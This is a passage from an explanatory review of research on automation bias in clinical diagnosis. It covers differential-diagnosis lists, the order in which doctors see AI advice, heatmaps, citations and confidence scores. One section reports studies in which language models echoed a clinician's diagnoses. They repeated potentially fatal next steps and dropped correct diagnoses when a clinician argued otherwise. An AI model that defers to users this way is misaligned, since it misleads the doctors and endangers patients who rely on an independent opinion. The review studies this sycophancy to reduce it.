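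The shorter reading time is harder to explain this way, because Bayes' rule specifies what to conclude from the evidence but not when to stop reading it. A reader in a hurry might reasonably stop once further facts are unlikely to change the diagnosis, and would reach that point sooner after a strong early clue. Whether the students stopped too soon would then depend on how often such clues mislead in ordinary practice, which an experiment made up of misleading cases can't show.

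Al Essa and colleagues also acknowledge that faster reading has more than one possible cause. Some students may have kept considering the evidence but looked mainly for facts that confirmed their first idea. Reading time can't distinguish this from giving up the search, but either could lead a student to overlook the abnormal liver on the second screen.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

In principle, a program that lists many diseases protects against premature closure by reminding the doctor of alternatives. Kostopoulou and colleagues found some evidence that it does. In their experiment, 297 general practitioners in England each diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking for whatever information they wanted. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything, another gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of diseases that their questions had not yet ruled out, and a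 third saw no list.

Doctors with the early list were right in 69% of cases, compared with 65% for those with the late list and 63% for those without one. Only the early list improved accuracy significantly. Kostopoulou and colleagues had expected this, because doctors who have already settled on an explanation may be less open to other suggestions. The groups did not differ detectably in how much information they sought.

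The early lists were unlikely to mislead anyone, however, because they always included the right diagnosis. They contained an average of 17 diseases in random order, so the doctors had no top-ranked answer to settle on. The doctors also had to keep the list on screen for at least 20 seconds. The result shows that a complete list can help if doctors see it early, but a real program will sometimes omit the patient's disease.

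Kourtidis and colleagues tried to find out why early lists help. They expected a list to make doctors less certain of their first idea and more willing to keep looking. In one experiment, 248 family doctors and trainees gave an initial diagnosis for each of two patients and could then request up to seven more facts, all written to be neutral. For the second patient, they also saw a list of 12 possible diagnoses before requesting the facts.

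The list barely affected the search. Doctors requested an average of 4.4 facts with the list and 4.2 without it, and changed their diagnosis in 15% and 19% of cases, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. But they rated the neutral facts as slightly, and significantly, more supportive of their own diagnosis when they had seen the list (5.8 out of 10, compared with 5.5).

Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that the list may have reassured the doctors, because it usually included the diagnosis they had already chosen. The list always came with the second patient, though, so practice could also have affected the ratings. The doctors' initial confidence was more clearly related to how much they searched. Each additional point of certainty on a ten-point scale went with about 8% fewer requests for information.

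Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, tested what happens when software leaves the right disease off its list of suggested diagnoses. Their randomised trial involved 22 doctors at a Japanese university hospital and 16 written cases, based on histories that the software had taken from real patients. Half the doctors also saw the software's ten suggested diagnoses for each case. The researchers chose the cases so that the list included the right diagnosis in only eight of the 16. The doctors had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if any of the three was right.

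| Cases | Correct with AI list | Correct without AI list |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Right diagnosis missing from the list | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

The lists seem to have helped when they included the right diagnosis and hurt when they didn't, with almost no effect overall. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and the apparent harm amounts to seven fewer correct answers out of 88. Doctors who never saw the lists also did much worse on the cases where the list lacked the right diagnosis, so most of the difference between the first two rows comes from those cases being harder.

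The same researchers found a clearer effect when they looked at every diagnosis the doctors had written. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), 70.2% of the diagnoses from doctors who saw the AI's lists matched something on them, compared with 55.1% from doctors who did not. The difference was about as large when the right diagnosis was missing from the AI's list. It was 10 percentage points for the doctors' first choices and 18 to 19 points for their second and third.

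The lists did not appear to cut the search short. Doctors who saw them wrote about as many diagnoses as the others and took slightly longer, a median of 103 seconds per case compared with 90. The lists mainly changed which diseases the doctors considered, and a wrong suggestion could replace a doctor's own correct idea. However, the task was poorly suited to detecting premature closure, because it called for up to three diagnoses whatever the doctor thought of the first and did not let doctors order tests.

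Doctors in the trial also used the AI's list in two different ways. Most interns said they looked at it soon after reading the case, while most of the more experienced doctors said they formed their own ideas first. The researchers didn't control the order, so the trial can't show which was safer.

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers had 20 clinicians work through 302 difficult published cases. Two clinicians worked on each case, and each listed possible diagnoses before getting help. One then used internet search and other ordinary references, while the other could also use AMIE, a language model that Google had adapted for diagnosis. Clinicians with access to AMIE added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. Those with ordinary references alone added it in 37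 and dropped it in 12.

Clinicians may have dropped some of the 11 correct diagnoses simply because they reconsidered their answers, since about as many disappeared without AMIE. AMIE also seems to have broadened the search, as the median list grew from six diagnoses to eight. But outside an experiment, a patient might have to undergo a test for each disease added to the list.

More recent trials also found that language models improve diagnosis on average. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI assistance and 65% without it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that accuracy on complex kidney cases rose from 37.2% to 57.5% with AI assistance, and that clinicians rarely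 changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The model alone scored 77.1% on those cases, so the clinicians passed over many correct suggestions.

### Before or after the doctor's own answer

An obvious precaution against premature closure is to make doctors give their own answer before they see the AI's suggestion, and some workflows require this. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse, using a customised version of GPT-4. The 70 participants, nearly all specialists or trainees in internal medicine in the United States, had an hour to work through up to six written cases.

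The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis before giving an answer. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answer into the AI, and could revise their answer after reading its response. In both groups, the AI could produce a summary that compared its answer with the doctor's and criticised each diagnosis. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from, giving points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

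Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75%. Both AI groups did significantly better than the group without AI, but the difference of 3 percentage points between them could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which together carried four of the 19 points, and this difference was statistically significant.

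This result counts against a rule that doctors should always read the case and answer before they look at the AI's opinion. The AI-first group did at least as well overall and better on the decisions that matter most to the patient. If seeing the AI first generally damaged doctors' judgment, that group should have done worse, especially on the final diagnosis. Because the AI alone scored about 90%, doctors who started from its analysis usually had a good starting point, and adjusting too little from a good answer does little harm.

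The trial does not show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors or report results separately for cases in which the AI made them. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's advice in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). The AI-first group has no equivalent figure because those doctors never recorded an unaided answer for comparison. Pesapane later found that wrong advice misled mammogram readers about as often in either order.

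The comparison with conventional resources has a similar weakness. The 75% comes from the AI-second doctors' own initial answers, so some of their improvement to 82% may come from having a second attempt. The AI-first doctors had no second attempt, and the researchers compared them with a different set of doctors. The AI-first doctors' advantage on the final diagnosis and next steps was a secondary result from a trial with only six cases, and the researchers call the study exploratory.

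The two groups also used the AI differently. A third of the AI-second doctors asked it nothing after the required exchange, compared with 11% of the AI-first doctors. Seeing the AI's analysis first may have encouraged doctors to question it rather than accept the first suggestion and stop. The analysis itself also differed between the groups, because in the AI-second group the AI's input included the doctor's answer.

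### A second opinion that repeats the first

When the researchers read the conversations from the trial, they noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis often repeated the doctor's ideas. They checked a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. In 48% of the cases where the AI was used second, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses.

Some agreement would occur anyway, since a doctor and an AI may independently arrive at the same diagnoses. To estimate how much, the researchers compared the AI's output from the AI-first group, generated without access to any doctor's answer, with AI-second doctors' initial answers to the same cases. All three diagnoses matched in only 3% of these comparisons. The recommended next steps matched completely in 52% of the AI-second cases and 24% of the AI-first cases.

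The researchers had tried to prevent this. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, quotes the instruction for the model to conduct its "independent analysis" before considering the physician's input. But a language model generates its reply from all the text it receives, and the physician's answer was already part of that text.

AI advice can lead to premature closure even if the doctor considers the case before consulting the AI. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia, tells the AI so, and receives a well-written analysis that also favours pneumonia. The doctor may stop looking because two opinions seem to agree, although the second was partly a copy of the first. Fluent prose may make the agreement more convincing, but Sánchez found no study that had directly tested whether fluent prose makes automation bias more likely.

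A second opinion that repeats the doctor's diagnoses can still be useful. The AI in the trial offered five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the doctor's and still add two more. The doctor's diagnoses might also be correct, and then the AI should repeat them. The danger is greatest when the doctor has left out the right diagnosis and the AI would have found it on its own.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how often this happens in a much larger simulation. They tested eight language models on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Some models had several settings for how much they reason before answering, which made 21 versions in all. Each version received every case in three forms: alone, with an expert's opinion that included the right diagnosis, and with a misleading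 opinion that left it out. The researchers ran each combination 20 times and told the models to do their own analysis.

The misleading opinion reduced the share of AI lists that contained the right diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The reduction was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Llama 3.3 lost 17.2, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 with it. More reasoning did not consistently help every model.

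The expert's opinion improved the lists by an average of 20.4 points. The expert had already named the right disease, so a model could get it right by copying that answer, and the gain doesn't mean the models reasoned that much better.

Models also repeated dangerous advice. The misleading opinions included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, and clinicians rated how much harm each step could cause. Of the steps rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 attempts and 30% in more than half of its attempts. The version of Gemini 3 Pro with the most reasoning repeated 11% at least once. A doctor who proposes a dangerous test and sees it again in the AI's plan could easily mistake the repetition for approval.

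In a further experiment, a simulated clinician argued with the models about their diagnoses. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis when a model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one when it was right. The last column of the table is the first percentage divided by the second, which gives a rough likelihood ratio for the model's agreement with the clinician. The ratio is rough because the two percentages come from different sets of cases.

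| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3, without extended reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3, with extended reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, with the most reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |

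Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o accepted nearly every argument, so their agreement was almost no evidence that an argument was correct. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was much harder to mislead, and its agreement was stronger evidence. But it also rejected about three-quarters of the correct arguments, so a doctor who was right would often have failed to persuade it.

The effect of giving reasons also depended on the model. GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 46% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one and in 17% when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with 43% when the clinician gave reasons and 74% when the clinician did not. A way of presenting a case that helps a doctor get an independent second opinion from one model may therefore make another model more likely to agree with the doctor's mistake.

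These simulations included no real doctors, so they show how far a model's output shifts, but not how often the shift would mislead anyone. They do suggest that the earlier trial's results may depend on its choice of model. That trial used a customised GPT-4, and GPT-4o was the most easily influenced model in the tests with misleading opinions. Doctors who answer first might gain more from a model that is less influenced by their answers.

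A change in wording helped in some of the simulations. When the clinician began by saying they were not confident in their reasoning, GPT-5 recovered the accuracy it had lost to the misleading opinion. For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the AI's diagnosis before telling it the clinician's.

The software could generate its diagnosis from the case alone and store it until the doctor has answered, so that each answers independently. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement. In their AI-first group, the doctors saw the AI's opinion before they answered, and in the AI-second group, the AI received the doctors' opinions before it answered.

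## What explanations, heatmaps and citations do to wrong advice

A doctor who receives an AI's opinion, before or after forming their own, still has to decide whether to believe it. Developers often try to help by adding information to the answer, such as a coloured map of the areas of the image that influenced it, passages from a guideline, or a confidence percentage. They hope a doctor who sees the reasons for a wrong answer will notice the reasons are bad. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the FDA has called on developers to let clinicians review their software's logic.

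But explanations can also make a mistake more convincing. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this could happen. Busy readers may pick out whatever part of an explanation justifies what they already intended to do, or they may assume the AI is sound just because it provides a sophisticated explanation.

Explanations may help people tell right advice from wrong, or they may just make people trust all advice more. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the study included only cases in which the advice was correct, so either effect could have produced the benefit.

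### What a heatmap shows

Most explanations of AI output in medical imaging are heatmaps, also called saliency maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In 37 of them, the explanation was a heatmap or another display that scores parts of the input by importance.

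One way to make a heatmap is to cover a small patch of the image, run the model again and record how much its output changes. The software repeats this across the whole image and colours each patch by the size of the change. If covering a mass lowers the predicted probability of cancer from 80% to 30%, the mass will be bright red. Grad-CAM, the most common method in the review, produces a similar map without covering anything. It calculates how strongly the output depends on activity in each part of a late layer of the network, then stretches the resulting coarse grid over the original image.

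A heatmap shows the reader where to look, as did the box around a suspicious area in the study by Bernstein and colleagues. It doesn't show which features of that area affected the model's output. The highlighted patch looks the same whether the output depended on the ragged edge of a mass, its brightness, or a metal marker on top of it.

A heatmap can expose only some errors. If a model predicts pneumonia because of something in the patient's bones, the heatmap will highlight the bones, and a reader can see that something is wrong. If a cancer-detection model responds to the right shadow but misclassifies it, the heatmap will highlight a sensible place. The reader then has to decide whether the shadow is cancer, just as they would without the heatmap.

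Even an accurate heatmap can be hard to interpret. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022), Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues asked four radiologists to judge whether 200 breast masses were benign or malignant. The radiologists found the heatmaps unintuitive at first, because the colour mostly traced the tumour's border, while they were looking for asymmetry and distortion. Their accuracy was 75.0% without AI and 75.3% with the heatmap alone. When they changed an answer because of the heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% for other changes.

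Ud Din and colleagues review a larger experiment by Jin and colleagues (2024), in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of it were changed for the worse.

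### Heatmaps from a deliberately biased model

In a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

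The clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI, the next six with an AI's ratings, and a ninth with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. The ratings came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from models the researchers had trained to be biased for the other three. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

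The researchers intended the biased models' heatmaps to look obviously wrong. The heatmap for the model that relied on age, for example, could highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows their accuracy with AI, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

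| Source of the AI's ratings | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a gain of 7.2 points, the top of that interval, would have left more than a third of the loss. Most of the loss came from clinicians accepting diagnoses the patients did not have.

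The comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps is strong evidence because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups. The comparison with unaided accuracy is weaker because clinicians always assessed the patients without AI first.

Zwaan and colleagues pointed out that a drop in accuracy after wrong advice does not by itself show that clinicians are biased. But clinicians who saw heatmaps had evidence that the biased ratings deserved little weight. A pneumonia rating that depends on the patient's age adds nothing for a clinician who already knows that age. Clinicians who understood this and still followed the rating would have shown automation bias.

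Many of the clinicians probably didn't understand the heatmaps. Two-thirds were unaware that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope. A clinician who doesn't know that a model can infer a patient's age from bones may see a red patch over a rib and assume it refers to the lung underneath.

### Heatmaps that seemed to help

Pesapane and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The recommendation was a category modelled on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a breast finding is. In 30% of cases, the researchers secretly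 moved the category up or down by one.

In some of the altered cases, radiologists saw the AI's category before deciding, and in the others they answered first and could then revise their answer. The table shows how often they followed the wrong category.

| When the AI's category appeared | Category alone | Category with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
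| After the radiologist's first answer | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The errors in the second row are harmful reversals. Heatmaps roughly halved the errors whether the AI came first or second. The researchers' adjusted model gives a smaller benefit than the raw counts. When the AI came first, the model estimates that heatmaps cut the odds of following wrong advice by 44%, compared with 62% from the raw counts.

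The heatmaps may not account for all of the improvement, because they always came in the last phase. The radiologists had already read the mammograms twice and spent one phase with an AI that was wrong in at least three cases out of ten, so they may have learned to trust it less. If so, they should also have rejected more of its correct advice. On the unaltered cases, their accuracy was 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% without AI, so they had not stopped using the advice altogether. But practice could also have raised their accuracy on these cases.

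The heatmaps may also have revealed that the researchers had altered the model's advice. Suppose the model put a mass in category 4, which normally leads to a biopsy, and the researchers lowered it to category 3, "probably benign". If they drew the heatmap from the unaltered model, it would still show what had led the model to category 4. A radiologist who saw a bright patch covering a suspicious-looking mass might well doubt the reassuring category next to it. A real error would not produce this mismatch, because the category and the heatmap would come from the same faulty calculation. The mismatch may have been hard to notice, though, since software often scales heatmaps so that the most important area is bright whatever category the model assigns.

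Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues avoided the problem of phase order by giving different explanations to different people. They recruited 92 radiologists to grade both breasts on 15 mammograms. Of the 30 suggested grades, 8 were wrong, mostly by one category. The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into seven groups, three of which differed in the explanations available. The first of these had only the suggested grades, the second could also open a heatmap, and the third could open a heatmap and a bar chart showing how much features such as the shape and margin of a mass had supposedly contributed to the grade.

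The radiologists chose the right grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. Errors did not differ significantly between the three groups, but the groups averaged only 13 radiologists each, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, marking the area most likely to look abnormal. The heatmaps therefore always highlighted a plausible area and could not have revealed a bad reason for a suggestion.

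Heatmaps halved the errors in one of the two mammography experiments and made no detectable difference in the other, although the tasks and the shares of wrong advice were similar. This makes it more likely that the order of the phases or a mismatch between heatmap and category explains part of the benefit that Pesapane and colleagues found.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

A language model can back up its answer with text that a doctor can check against the claim. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers from the passages it finds, and cites them. They tested it with 46 doctors working in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, many about diagnosis or treatment.

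The doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and judged whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources so that doctors would not trust a passage just because it came from a famous textbook.

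Accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. CORA's answer was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, it must have matched the correct answer that the doctor abandoned.

Chanda and colleagues also measured RAIR (how often doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice) and RSR (how often doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice). Both depended heavily on whether the doctor thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

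| | Doctor saw a supporting citation | Doctor saw none | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, and in 2 of 25 cases when no citation did.

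This association doesn't prove that the citations caused the reversals. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign citations to be supportive or unsupportive. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have read the passages generously. The researchers reminded the doctors before every rating to judge support separately from correctness, but this may not have been enough. Doctors who were unsure of their own answer may also have been both easier to persuade and more likely to see support.

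Following a supported answer was also usually sensible. Three doctors rated the citations for 192 questions, and the researchers used the majority rating. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions with a supporting citation and 65.8% of those without one. These figures suggest that about 85% of its correct answers and 46% of its wrong ones had support. The likelihood ratio for a supporting citation is therefore about 1.9, so seeing one should nearly double a doctor's odds that the answer is right, while seeing none should cut those odds to about a quarter.

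The doctors would have done better to follow CORA more often. When only CORA or only the doctor was right, and a citation seemed supportive, CORA was right 121 times and the doctor 23 times. When no citation seemed supportive, CORA was right 50 times and the doctor 25. Doctors who always accepted CORA's answer would have scored 87.5%. They could not have known this, because nobody told them how accurate CORA was or whether its advice on any question had been correct.

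Such a policy would be riskier in practice. The researchers used only questions for which the software rated its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. CORA would probably make more mistakes on the remaining questions, and doctors who had learned to trust its citations would be poorly prepared for them.

A citation can be about the right subject without supporting the answer. Suppose a system recommends doxycycline for a pregnant woman with rosacea and cites a passage saying that doxycycline treats rosacea. The passage is genuine and names the right disease and drug, but it doesn't mention pregnancy, during which doctors normally avoid doxycycline. Chanda and colleagues argue that a citation like this may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

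Because every doctor saw citations, their experiment can't test that argument directly or show how much the citations contributed to the rise in accuracy. Some of the rise may have come from taking a second look at the question. The researchers propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match their topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

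### Confidence scores

A confidence score can show how much weight an answer deserves, though it doesn't explain the answer. Thomas Dratsch, who worked on the study of 92 radiologists, suggests in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. This can work only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

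Suppose a calibrated AI gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and another 100 with 60%. About five of the first hundred and 40 of the second will be wrong. Readers who accept the confident answers and carefully check the others can catch many of the 40 errors, but they are likely to miss the five. A high confidence score makes a wrong answer more persuasive, as a supporting citation does, although readers may still be much better off overall.

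A model's confidence can be misleading when the images differ from those it was trained on. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a model that had performed well on its own test images but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from an Australian hospital. In the study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, each looked at three examinations of the arm or hand, first without AI help, then with a heatmap, and then with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

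The feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong, and not for students when the X-ray showed an abnormality. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study. Because the percentage always appeared with the diagnosis, the experiment doesn't show whether the number itself made people more careful or more willing to follow a wrong answer.

All four radiologists in the study by Jungmann and colleagues said that the model's stated certainty affected whether they changed their minds. A certainty of 70% to 80% with a plausible heatmap was enough. The radiologists were right about 75% of the time on their own, so even if the model's percentages were calibrated, a certainty in that range would justify a change mainly when they were unsure. Their accuracy rose to 77.8% when they saw the prediction, its certainty and the heatmap, a small but statistically significant improvement.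 They received the prediction and the certainty at the same stage, so the gain may have come from either.

Other experiments give little reason to expect that numbers alone will solve the problem. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI's predictions as probabilities and still became less accurate when those predictions were in the middle of the range. Patterson and Kunar's volunteers did better with definite warnings of cancer than with warnings that cancer was "likely". Ud Din and colleagues also describe a breast cancer experiment by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025), in which 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations: first confidence scores, then maps of the tumour's location, then both. Accuracy fell as the detail increased, and the clinicians did better with the simplest display, which gave no explanation.

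### Whether the reader can check the answer

An explanation helps a clinician reject wrong advice only if it looks different when the advice is wrong and they can recognise the difference, which helps reconcile these results. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased models' heatmaps did look different, but most clinicians seem not to have realised what that meant. Pesapane and colleagues tested breast radiologists, who were better placed to spot a mismatch between a heatmap and a category, even if the researchers had created it with their alterations. Doctors using CORA could read the passages it cited, but nearly half of its wrong answers came with passages that seemed to support them.

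To help clinicians catch wrong advice, an explanation also has to make checking the advice quicker than doing the task again. If an AI gives a maximum dose and cites the guideline sentence that states it, a doctor can compare the two in seconds. A heatmap over a breast mass doesn't save time in this way, because the radiologist still has to work out whether the mass is malignant. When checking takes a long time, a busy reader may skip it and trust the advice because it came with an explanation.

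Clinicians don't seem to examine explanations very closely. In the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of cases where they had one, but kept it open for only 13% of the reading time. They looked at the bar charts for more than two seconds in 9% of cases. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), in which physicians paid no more attention to an AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

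Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to safety. Of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong output. Two found that explanations helped, two found that explanations did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

In both studies with good results, clinicians had something to compare. Cabitza and colleagues (2025) gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and matched their trust more closely to the AI's performance. In Cabitza and colleagues (2024), 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these methods work because clinicians have to weigh alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted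 area. Both results need repeating because the studies had so few participants. Comparing cases or arguments also takes time, which a radiologist with a long worklist may not have.

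## Experience, time pressure and training

Checking an AI's advice takes skill and time, so wrong advice should mislead inexperienced and hurried clinicians most. In the best-known test of how experience matters, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, each shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

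| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. They resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but still gave the wrong category in more than half of those cases. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies in a clinic.

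These figures show that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but they are not estimates of what happens in practice. As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of tools in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers also acknowledged having no readings without AI for comparison. The two columns therefore come from different mammograms. The 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, and correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the first column.

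Overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. If radiologists responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in this experiment, whatever the error rate, then with a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases, the inexperienced group would be right 62% of the time and the very experienced group 71%. With a tool that was wrong in 5% of cases, the figures would be 77% and 80%. In practice, though, readers may be less alert to errors when errors are rare.

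### What experience changes

Under Bayes' rule, readers should give more weight to the same advice when their own opinion is less reliable, so inexperienced readers may follow it more often without trusting machines more. The suggestions in the last 40 cases were right 70% of the time. A trainee who would be right 60% of the time alone would be more accurate accepting all of them, despite repeating every AI mistake. A specialist who would be right 80% of the time alone would do better to ignore them.

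The readers most harmed by wrong advice are therefore often those most helped by correct advice, as with the trainees in the aneurysm study. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* makes the same point about AI that looks for a collapsed lung, citing a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most. But experienced doctors can also gain a lot. In the pneumothorax study itself, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

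Two 2026 studies of radiology residents (doctors training to become radiologists) illustrate the risk and the benefit. The risk is clearest in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the simulation mentioned earlier. Ten of its 20 residents were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation. They read 15 invented cases, each with a written description of the findings and an AI estimate of cancer risk. The researchers randomly gave each resident one of two sets of estimates, so every case had a suitable estimate for some residents and a wrong one for others. The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points.

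The junior residents chose the right management in 58 of 75 cases when the estimate was suitable and in 34 of 75 when it was wrong. For cancers alone, their score fell from 23 of 25 to 12 of 25. The senior residents' score hardly changed, from 68 of 75 with suitable estimates to 67 of 75 with wrong ones. They also seem to have recognised the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the juniors.

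The juniors may have based their decisions largely on the AI's number. When that number was suitable, they managed 92% of the cancers correctly but put only 44% in the right BI-RADS group. The seniors' resistance is less likely to carry over to a clinic. They read written descriptions, so anyone who knew the BI-RADS rules well could work out the answer without the AI. With a real mammogram, the radiologist first has to find the abnormality and judge what it looks like.

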